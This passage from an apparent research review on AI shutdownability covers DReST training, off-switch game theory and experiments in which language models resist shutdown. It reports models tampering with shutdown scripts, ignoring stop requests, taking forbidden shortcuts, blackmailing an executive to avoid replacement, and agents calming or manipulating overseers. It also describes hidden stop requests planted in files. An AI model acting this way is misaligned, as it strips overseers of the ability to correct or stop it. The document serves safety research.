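| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The agents trained with DReST were far from perfectly neutral. An agent that chose one of two lengths 79 per cent of the time would score about 0.74 for neutrality. The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary agents on the test grids but less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

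These agents only moved around grids, so they couldn't be used to test how DReST affects an agent that might influence a person. The same researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it 100 written scenarios in which it could influence a human overseer to get a higher expected reward. A model trained with the ordinary reward did so 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model 47 per cent. But each scenario had only two options, so a model that had learned to answer at random would also choose to influence the overseer about half the time.

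A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* provides better evidence. It describes using DReST to train two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written tasks. Each task offered a short run and a long run, each with a good and a bad result. The models then faced 500 choices of a kind they had not seen in training, in which they could give something up to change when they would be shut down.

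In one scenario, a model is drafting a mayor's speech and has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early. The draft will score 4 if that happens and 9 if it doesn't. The model can lower the chance to 30 per cent, but the effort takes a point off both scores. Lowering the chance still raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximises expected score will do it, but a neutral one won't.

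DReST reduced Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Random answers would have moved both towards 0.5, so the models had learned something more specific. Before training, paying was the most likely answer in more than half of the scenarios for both models, but afterwards it almost never was. Still, a neutral agent would never pay, and a model that pays three times in ten can't be trusted not to interfere with its overseer.

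In further tests, when changing the shutdown time would improve the score for every length, Qwen favoured the change, as a neutral agent should, but Llama remained reluctant. Llama may have learned a general dislike of changing shutdown times, and Thornley doesn't trust that kind of lesson to hold in new situations.

POST is meant as a backstop for agents whose other goals have gone wrong, but training it reliably might be as hard as getting those goals right. Thornley expects it to be easier, because POST is simple and developers can observe length directly. Neither the gridworlds nor the written choices test this in an agent that can plan its own ways around a guard.

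### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the proofs but argues that they don't show that an AI about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down. One objection is to the informal argument that staying on helps with almost any goal. An agent may have many goals, and staying on may help with some but conflict with others, such as respecting people's preferences. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, which gives the agent further reasons to stop.

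This is a good objection to the claim that nearly every agent will try to stay on. It is weaker against the Second Theorem, because an agent's preferences between runs already reflect all its goals and how it weighs them. Adding goals may change whether the agent prefers a longer run or a shorter one, but won't by itself create the ties that would make it leave the button alone.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about what agents learn from training. They assume an agent is equally likely to end up with any goal that would have produced the right behaviour in training. Then, in a new situation, each goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart that favours some state the agent can keep returning to. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to favour shutdown.

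Thorstad objects that training also shapes behaviour in situations the agent hasn't met. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one and could do many other things with it. Current AI systems also learn general ideas such as theft, so they are unlikely to treat every possible goal as equally good in a new case. They may similarly learn that they should honour a request to shut down. This objection doesn't affect Thornley's theorems, because they don't assume that all these goals are equally likely.

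Thorstad's main objection is that the First Theorem describes what the agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. An agent can prefer to keep running and still prefer to shut down once asked, like the dog that wants to keep its find but drops it on command. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

If the agent takes the request as a warning and comes to prefer being shut down, the First Theorem predicts that it will try to get the button pressed. If it cares about respecting requests, it no longer meets the condition of not caring whether it has tried to influence the button. Thornley has doubts about training an agent to dislike trying to influence the button. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this dislike separately only if the agent would otherwise ignore people's wishes.

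But the guard might never ask. An agent that obeys every request can still prefer that nobody makes one, and can calm the guard beforehand, much as a dog that drops things on command may learn to pick them up out of sight. An agent that values the request as information has less reason to do this, since it would want to hear the warning. (Designs that make an agent uncertain of its own goals build on this idea.)

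### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's remaining objection is that neutrality makes agents perform worse. In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always delays its shutdown collects 4, while a perfectly neutral agent delays it half the time and collects 3 on average. If the coin worth 4 were worth 100 instead, the agents would average 100 and 51. Both agents get the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues measure it separately for each episode length. They acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

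Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes. This person reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. Their mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley had already considered a similar case, in which a stranger asks for $10 to protect a parked car. The owner would rather not have paid whether or not the windscreen is broken, but should pay, because paying makes a broken windscreen less likely. According to Thornley, refusing to pay is a mistake only because the owner prefers losing $10 to having a broken windscreen. The neutral agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own standards it isn't making a mistake.

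This defends the agent's rationality, but people who want the coins still lose out. Some of that loss is intended, since an agent that won't delay its own shutdown must give up whatever the delay would have earned. Thornley also expects agents to choose lengths at random only when they can fix the length exactly, as in training. In the real world, an agent that follows Neutrality+ would make long-term investments and pursue its goals competently.

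A neutral agent would also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99 per cent likely, while working makes it only 1 per cent likely. The expected total is $3 from stealing and $100 from working. But stealing earns a dollar more than working whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals.

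Thornley admits this is a drawback, but notes that the agent then lets people shut it down. They can retrain it to care about the law as well as money, and repeat the process whenever it does something else they dislike. They would need to get only its neutrality right on the first attempt. As long as people can recover from the agent's mistakes, this is an advantage over an agent that resists correction.

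Thorstad calls the loss of performance a safety tax and argues that developers should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept it. Developers can't get that probability from the theorems, because the theorems show what follows from certain preferences, not which preferences training will produce.

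## Which designs make the agent want humans to keep the button?

A neutral agent leaves its shutdown button alone, but it won't use any resources just to repair a broken one. Some researchers have tried to design an agent that does better, by its own utility function, when people can stop it. The best-known design makes the agent unsure of what people want, so that it learns something it needs to know when someone presses the button.

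### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, describes a game between a robot and a human. The robot has a plan. It can bypass the human and carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know how much utility the plan would bring.

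Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 0.2 chance that it is worth −20. The human knows which is true. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

| Robot's move | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass the human | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the plan and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

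Waiting is worth 4 more than bypassing the human, because the human stops the plan when it would do harm. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch, and would give up as much as 4 to repair a broken one. It also has no reason to provoke the human into pressing the switch, because that would stop good plans as well as harmful ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the human is rational, meaning that the human allows the plan exactly when its utility is not negative. Waiting is then never worse than the other two moves, and it is better than both if the robot thinks the plan could turn out good or bad. Thorstad's agent that treats a request to stop as a warning reasons similarly.

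In the guard example, the guard's ability to respond to danger gave the AI a reason to hide the danger, but the same ability gives this robot a reason to keep the switch, because the robot is trying to maximise the human's utility and the human knows more about that utility. If a coin toss decided whether the robot stopped, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the robot would bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that Soares and colleagues could achieve indifference at best because they in effect modelled the human as a coin toss of this kind.

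### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot waits only if e is below one third. If the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, bypassing the human is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it waits only if e is below about 2 per cent. A robot that is certain the plan is good has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance of a mistaken press is a reason to bypass the switch.

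A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot can also be confident in its decision when that decision is wrong.

They also study a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's utility follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

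σ² × r − |μ| × C

Here r is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to approve the plan as its utility rises, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first part is large when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions track the plan's quality. The second part is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

A robot with no idea what people want can't do anything useful for them, so designers can't just make it as uncertain as possible. And as a robot learns more about what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to wait for a human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

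*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics. That could help designers predict when a robot will defer, if they know what it believes.

Even a perfectly rational human may know too little to use the switch well. Suppose that half the time, the robot can see that its plan is worth 10. The rest of the time it can't tell, and the plan is worth 10 if a light that only the human can see is green, and −20 if the light is red. The light is equally likely to be either colour. If the robot always waits, a human who sees red doesn't know whether the robot is sure of its plan. With a red light the plan is worth −5 on average, so the human presses the switch, and the robot's expected utility is 5. If the robot bypasses the switch when it is sure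 and waits when it isn't, its expected utility is 7.5.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI helping a perfectly rational human can do best by avoiding shutdown when the two have different information. In the example with the light, the robot could solve the problem by telling the human that it is sure. But the paper finds that allowing limited communication can make an AI defer less.

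*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading human answer can give an AI reason to act without asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks her utility from it is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. Asking first has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since Alice would turn the hotel down one time in ten. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, booking without asking is better. When Rob is less sure, with a range from −40 to 60, asking raises the expected utility from 10 to 18, so it remains the better choice at much higher error rates.

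Neth points out that deferring to Alice is different from learning her answer. Rob would never lose by hearing the answer if he could then ignore it. But deferring means obeying it, and with an error rate of 2 per cent, he would rather book the hotel even if she seemed to say no.

Some agents might not want the information. Neth notes that certain decision theories give extra weight to the worst case, which can lead an agent to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Even an agent that maximises expected utility can have reason to refuse free information if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. No practical agent is likely to be certain of this, because exact updating takes too much computation.

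Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore unreliable answers if Rob starts with reasonable beliefs about Alice. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers the task of specifying the right goal, and specifying the right initial beliefs about human preferences is presumably just as hard.

### When the agent's model of people is wrong

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* illustrates the effect of a mistake in those specifications. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot maximises a human's reward while learning what that reward is. In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the programmers made a sign error, which changes the −50 to 54 in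 the robot's calculations.

A robot with the sign error expects to get at least 2 from the risky action, whatever the human prefers. An order to shut down still gives it information about the human's preferences, but nothing it could learn about them would change its decision, so it ignores the order. This happens 5 per cent of the time, and the average loss of 2.5 is more than the robot can gain in all the other cases.

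Carey then hard-codes the robot to stop whenever it receives the shutdown order. The human can now tell it to take the safe action, and shut it down if it disobeys. This is worth 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can also take a route that avoids the place where the human can give the shutdown order, the faulty robot takes it, even though the order would still work. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because even a correctly programmed robot then shuts down instead of working.

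These cases break the requirements that Soares and colleagues set. The first robot doesn't shut down when told to, the second prevents the order, and the third seeks its own shutdown. Carey adds that the second case can represent a robot that removes its own shutdown mechanism, so it also breaks the requirement on successor agents.

A robot that took every possible programming error into account might still defer. Carey considers such a robot unrealistic, because no system can reason about all possible worlds and values, and engineers will have to use approximations that contain their own errors. People need a shutdown button most when their other assurances have failed, so Carey would prefer one that depends on a small module engineers can verify instead of on the robot's entire model of human preferences.

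### What the agent gains by influencing the human

If engineers put the switch out of the robot's reach, the robot has to propose its plan and wait, but it can choose what to tell the human.

In the first example, the plan is 80 per cent likely to be good. If the human errs 20 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12 × 0.2 = 5.6. If the robot explains the plan so clearly that the human makes no mistakes, waiting is worth 8, so the robot would give up as much as 2.4 to help the human judge correctly. An agent that merely doesn't care about the button has no such incentive.

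Now suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure of its plan and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. Proposing the plan without comment is worth 8.89. Persuading the human to approve it whether or not it is good is worth 9.7, the same as disabling the switch. A perfect explanation would be worth 9.9, so the robot prefers to explain honestly if that is about as easy as persuading. If the effort of a full explanation reduces its value by 0.2 more than the effort of a soothing one would, the robot does at least as well with the soothing one. Whenever the robot would gain by bypassing the switch, it would also gain by talking the human out of using it, as long as this takes little enough effort.

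The robot, Rob, could also change what the human, Alice, wants. Neth worries that Rob may have an incentive to make Alice's preferences easier to satisfy, and notes that letting her switch him off wouldn't solve this. If Rob's proposal itself makes Alice fond of expensive hotels, she will sincerely approve it.

Carey and Everitt give an example in which an agent manipulates someone and still learns what they want. An operator prefers one of three options and reports which. Manipulation shifts the report by one place, but an agent that knows this can shift it back. In their model, manipulating and decoding gives an expected utility above two thirds, while leaving the operator alone and obeying gives exactly two thirds, so the agent manipulates. If it is wrong about how this operator responds to manipulation, its expected utility is minus two thirds, which is worse than shutting down. Leaving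 the operator alone and obeying works equally well however the operator responds to manipulation.

*The Veto Variable* argues that even an agent with a correct goal of promoting human welfare may have reason to manage its overseers. Such a goal rules out destroying humanity, but only a few people can override the agent. Suppose the goal adds up the welfare of a million people, ten of whom are overseers. Even if controlling those ten wiped out all their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 100,000. The agent would accept this loss if escaping their veto let it increase everyone else's welfare by more. It might also influence the overseers or make itself indispensable to them without harming anyone much.

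This calculation assumes that controlling the overseers harms nobody else, and that the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. An agent that is unsure of its goal does value correction, by an amount that does not depend on the number of overseers. According to *The Veto Variable*, such an agent prefers to defer only if its uncertainty and human rationality meet the conditions of the off-switch game.

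### Ranking safety above the task

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot defers to the human because the human probably knows better. Nayebi instead gives the agent a utility function that ranks deference above the task. The agent gets +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.

Let α₁, α₃, α₄ and α₅ be the weights on deference, truthfulness, low impact and the task, and let B be the maximum absolute value of the task score. An agent that acts without approval loses 2α₁ on deference and can gain at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ from the other three terms. Nayebi requires this maximum gain to be less than the loss. For example, if B is 10 and the weights are 80, 42, 41 and 1, the agent loses 160 and can gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145.

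This agent waits even if the human often makes mistakes or knows less than it does, so it avoids the failures that come from human error and private information. But waiting doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a careless person may approve a harmful plan. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet Soares and colleagues' corrigibility requirements for a single round and still leave people worse off, and that an agent can benefit people while violating those requirements.

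The agent might still influence the guard by telling only comforting truths. Nayebi relies on the low-impact term to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. This term penalises an action for changing how well various side goals could be met, compared with doing nothing. Designers can include the chance that somebody presses the button as one of the side goals, which would penalise calming the guard. But the proofs don't require this, and the penalty would also apply to an honest warning that made the guard more likely to press.

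Over many rounds, the agent can create successors. Nayebi's theorem covers them by defining creation so that each successor inherits the same ranked values. The model therefore meets the fourth requirement by assumption, and engineers would have to enforce it in a real system. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker might rewrite an agent's values, no general procedure can determine whether the altered agent will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi doesn't present the design as a ready-made solution for current language models.

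*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines uncertainty with ranking. In its assistance game, a human sends the robot a set of example choices. The robot uses these to estimate the human's utility function, then acts at once, does nothing, or defers to the human. If the human is rational, the robot always stays under human supervision. If the human makes errors, the robot can stay under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what the human wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. The paper also allows for incomplete preferences, because people forced to choose between options they can't compare may answer inconsistently and look irrational to the robot.

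In the shutdown version, the robot can block a shutdown, cause one, or defer to the human's instruction. Benavoli and colleagues first assume that the human's preferences about shutdown are independent of their preferences about the task. Under that assumption, the robot adds a value for shutdown to a value for the task, so it will often gain by blocking a shutdown or causing one, which is Thornley's dilemma again.

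One design makes the value of shutdown depend on the instruction, since the instruction shows whether the person wants a shutdown. The robot also compares its options by obedience first and uses the task only to break ties, so no gain on the task can make up for evading an order. A ranking like this, in which no finite amount of one good adds up to any amount of another, is called "non-Archimedean".

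However, the human in the assistance game sends a message that depends only on their own preferences and errors. The robot has no chance to influence them first, whereas the AI in the guard example does. If that AI will obey any order it receives, its obedience score is the same whether or not the guard presses the button, so its choice depends on its expected task score. If a shutdown scores zero on the task, carrying on as normal has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and reassuring the guard has one of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The AI therefore reassures the guard, unless the designers also give absolute priority to leaving the guard's judgement alone. They would then have to define what counts as interfering with it.

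### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt specify the state the human should be in, so they don't have to define manipulation. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets the three conditions behind their guarantee of benefit: it and any subagents obey every request to shut down, it ensures that the human stays vigilant, and it is cautious, so that it can't make switching it off too harmful.

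Suppose an AI's work is worth 4 to the guard half the time and −10 the other half, and stopping it is worth 0. If the AI always reports that all is well, the report carries no information. Letting the AI continue is then worth −3 on average, so a vigilant guard always presses the button. A guard who believes the report and leaves the AI running isn't vigilant, so the AI isn't shutdown instructable. If the AI reports that all is well only when its work is worth 4, the guard can let it work in those cases and stop it in the others, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average.

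Soares and colleagues instead required that a corrigible agent not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Carey and Everitt give a practical reason for replacing this rule with vigilance. Whether an agent is attempting something depends partly on its intention, so a formal version of the rule would need a definition of intent. Vigilance depends on what the agent does and what happens as a result, so it is easier to test without looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximises a utility function.

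Requiring vigilance also rules out a failure that a ban on manipulation can allow. An indifferent agent gains nothing by warning the guard of a danger, so it may leave them unaware of it without manipulating anyone. If the guard then fails to press the button when they should, the agent is not shutdown instructable. In other respects, the vigilance requirement is weaker than the ban. It allows the agent to manipulate people about matters other than shutdown, provided it does enough good to compensate, and even to manipulate them into being vigilant.

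Carey and Everitt contrast this with an agent that works out when people would want it to stop. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, infers what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user says. Carey and Everitt call it "shutdown aligned" because it shuts down whenever it should. But if the user's values changed so that the user wanted the chatbot to obey, it would still disobey, and its expected value would fall to −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. They prove that an agent does at least as well as shutting down, across all changes in people's values that leave them vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

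Their algorithm for building a shutdown-instructable agent maximises any reward subject to the three conditions. It works whenever some policy meets the conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a button.

Carey and Everitt suggest approximating the conditions by other means. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, interpretability tools could help detect lies, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. Their guarantee requires the human to be vigilant with probability one, and they expect that some of these methods will not meet that requirement.

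## Do today's AI systems try to influence their own shutdown?

Researchers can't directly measure how much utility a language model assigns to shutdown, so they create situations in which a model could avoid shutdown and count how often it tries. In some experiments, the model can tamper with the shutdown mechanism. In others, it receives a request to stop and can ignore it. In a few, a person decides whether to shut the model down, and the model can only try to change that person's mind. Those few most resemble the example of the AI and its guard.

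### A shutdown script within the model's reach

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

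When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. *Existential Indifference* (2026) puts the number of trials at more than 100,000 and gives a higher peak of 97 per cent under explicit instructions not to interfere. The two accounts may refer to different prompts, since the researchers varied the instruction's wording and position.

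Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) follows up on an earlier report of the same experiment. The researchers built their own version and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. They used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied |
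|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. When Gemini failed to comply despite the simpler instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 per cent of those cases, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive. They did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and warned that resistance might return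 in a modified version of the test.

This is good evidence against a survival drive in these models, but the argument about utility functions does not depend on one. The coffee robot has no reason to jam its off switch after it delivers the coffee, and the models in the last row of the table also complied once they had finished their task.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made a related objection, arguing that the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with the task but didn't consider that a strong enough reason to disobey a clear instruction. One of the researchers replied that resisting a shutdown because it interrupts a particular task is different from seeking to stay on in general, and that the former was enough to explain the results. The commenter thought the distinction mattered little, because an agent that worked out anew in each task that staying on was useful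 would behave much like one that always wanted to stay on.

The distinction does matter for prevention. If the resistance comes from a task in the prompt, adding a sentence to the prompt may remove it. Resistance that comes from a goal the model acquired in training might be harder to remove, and these experiments didn't test that case.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but gives four reasons not to conclude that an AI about to cause a catastrophe would do so. Schlatter and colleagues' maths task harmed nobody, and it was one task in one study. Once the models were told to comply, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. And Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the resistance with clearer instructions. But they didn't test Grok 4, the most resistant model, so their result doesn't show how it would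 have responded to their wording.

Later work has tested models on more than one task. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that policy usually forbade. In two of the jobs, the shortcut was to interfere with controls that would shut down a training run or the machine the model was working on. In both, the official procedure let the model request an extension. Such a request is also an attempt to influence the shutdown, but it is made openly and leaves the decision to people.

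In 1,680 runs across all seven jobs, the models took the shortcut 5.1 per cent of the time, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. An agent that weighs consequences would respond this way, because it loses more by obeying when the official procedure is blocked. But most models still obeyed in most runs, even when this meant failing at the job.

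### A request that the model can ignore

Models may recognise a staged shutdown as a test. *ShutdownMod* tries to avoid this by inserting requests to stop into recordings of agents at work. It uses 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions with real developers. It inserts six requests, such as a plain order to stop or a notice that the task has been cancelled, at ten points in each recording. The model can check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator.

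Seven models went through 63,000 of these trials. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developer sessions. The researchers also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature check. In a separate test, they hid unauthorised requests to stop in files and data that the models read while working, and the right response was to carry on. The table gives the percentage of genuine requests that each model failed to follow and the number of hidden requests that stopped it.

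| Model | Developer sessions | Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Terminal-Bench, without check | Stopped by hidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
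| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

These models are all from 2026, though several already have successors. The results without the signature check show how easily a tester can mistake caution for resistance. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench but none of the signed ones, and it was also very hard to stop with a hidden request. Gemini had the opposite weakness and stopped too readily. Strangers can shut down a model that stops for anyone, as happened to the agent in Perez's report that obeyed a man using its owner's name.

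Doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain every refusal. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation. In about a quarter of all the non-compliant responses in those sessions, the model put its task first. In one benchmark trial, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted its finished work. In another response, a model treated a warning about the computing budget, which included an order to stop, as a reason to work faster. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

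A model that stops readily doesn't necessarily want to be stopped. An agent with an incentive to get the button pressed would try to provoke a shutdown request, and *ShutdownMod* gives it no opportunity to do so. The experiments with maths problems and computing jobs also looked only for resistance, so none of these experiments provides much evidence about whether a model would seek its own shutdown. *Existential Indifference* examines what models write about their own ending when nothing is at stake, but a model that writes about its ending calmly, or even welcomes it, would not necessarily do anything to bring it about.

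*ShutdownMod* can similarly miss resistance to shutdown. Its researchers acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant. Of Soares and colleagues' requirements, the test measures whether an agent obeys a press of the shutdown button, but not whether the agent tries to prevent or cause one.

### A decision held by a person

In the best-known test of that kind of influence, *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed sixteen models in a fictional company where they could read and send emails. In the main version, the model's mission was to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive planned to wipe and replace the model at five o'clock that day, and that this executive was having an affair.

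The model could access no technical system except email, so it couldn't block the wipe itself and could only influence the executive. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports blackmail rates of 96 per cent for both Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, another account of the experiment, adds 95 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

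Several variations help to explain these rates:

- When the researchers removed the threats to the model and its goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.
- When they said the replacement would have the same goals as the model, some models still resorted to blackmail.
- When they told models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent, according to VentureBeat.
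- Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it thought it was being tested.

The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few alternatives. For example, other decision-makers were unavailable and wouldn't have changed their minds anyway. The researchers said that real deployments would usually offer better options, and that they had seen no such behaviour outside experiments. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, cites later work by Gomez in which giving models an independent channel for raising concerns reduced blackmail from about 39 to 1 per cent across ten models. So a legitimate way to object may stop a model from threatening people, even though it gives the model no control over the decision.

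The experiment shows that keeping a shutdown mechanism out of a model's reach does not always stop the model from trying to influence it. It is less clear why the models tried. Some of their written reasoning resembles the coffee robot's. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests and that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so".

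Hryszko argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because a pure utility maximiser would have no reason to object to a replacement that pursues the same goals equally well. That is true if the agent believes what it is told about the replacement. Some models wrote that they distrusted the replacement's intentions, which would give a maximiser a reason to object. Others simply wrote that self-preservation was critical.

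Hryszko argues that training rewards a model both for pleasing users and for suspecting them, so it turns to coercion when compliance no longer protects it. In 3,000 trials of a similar scenario on four models, Hryszko changed how the prompt described the relationship between the model and people, but not the model's goals or instructions. This reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercive responses from 41.5 to 19.0 per cent. The other three models produced too few coercive responses for a useful comparison.

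Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating AIs they had learned about from science fiction. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so they think that in unfamiliar situations as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on documents about Claude's intended values, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

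A different name or a friendlier prompt doesn't change what the model would gain by preventing its replacement, so neither should have had much effect if the model were simply maximising a fixed utility function for its mission. These results suggest that learned patterns of behaviour contributed to the threats, perhaps alongside reasoning about goals. The cause makes little difference to the executive being threatened, but it matters more to engineers, because removing the incentive from a utility function would not necessarily stop a model from imitating a story.

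### Newer models and less obvious influence

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can suppress the measured behaviour without improving how a model behaves elsewhere, which also makes misalignment harder to detect. Thornley raised the same concern about agents that learn to avoid only the methods of interference their developers punished.

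More promisingly, Anthropic got similar improvements by training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a task very different from the test. That model also did better in a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues still caution that perfect scores on their current tests don't guarantee safe behaviour in every situation.

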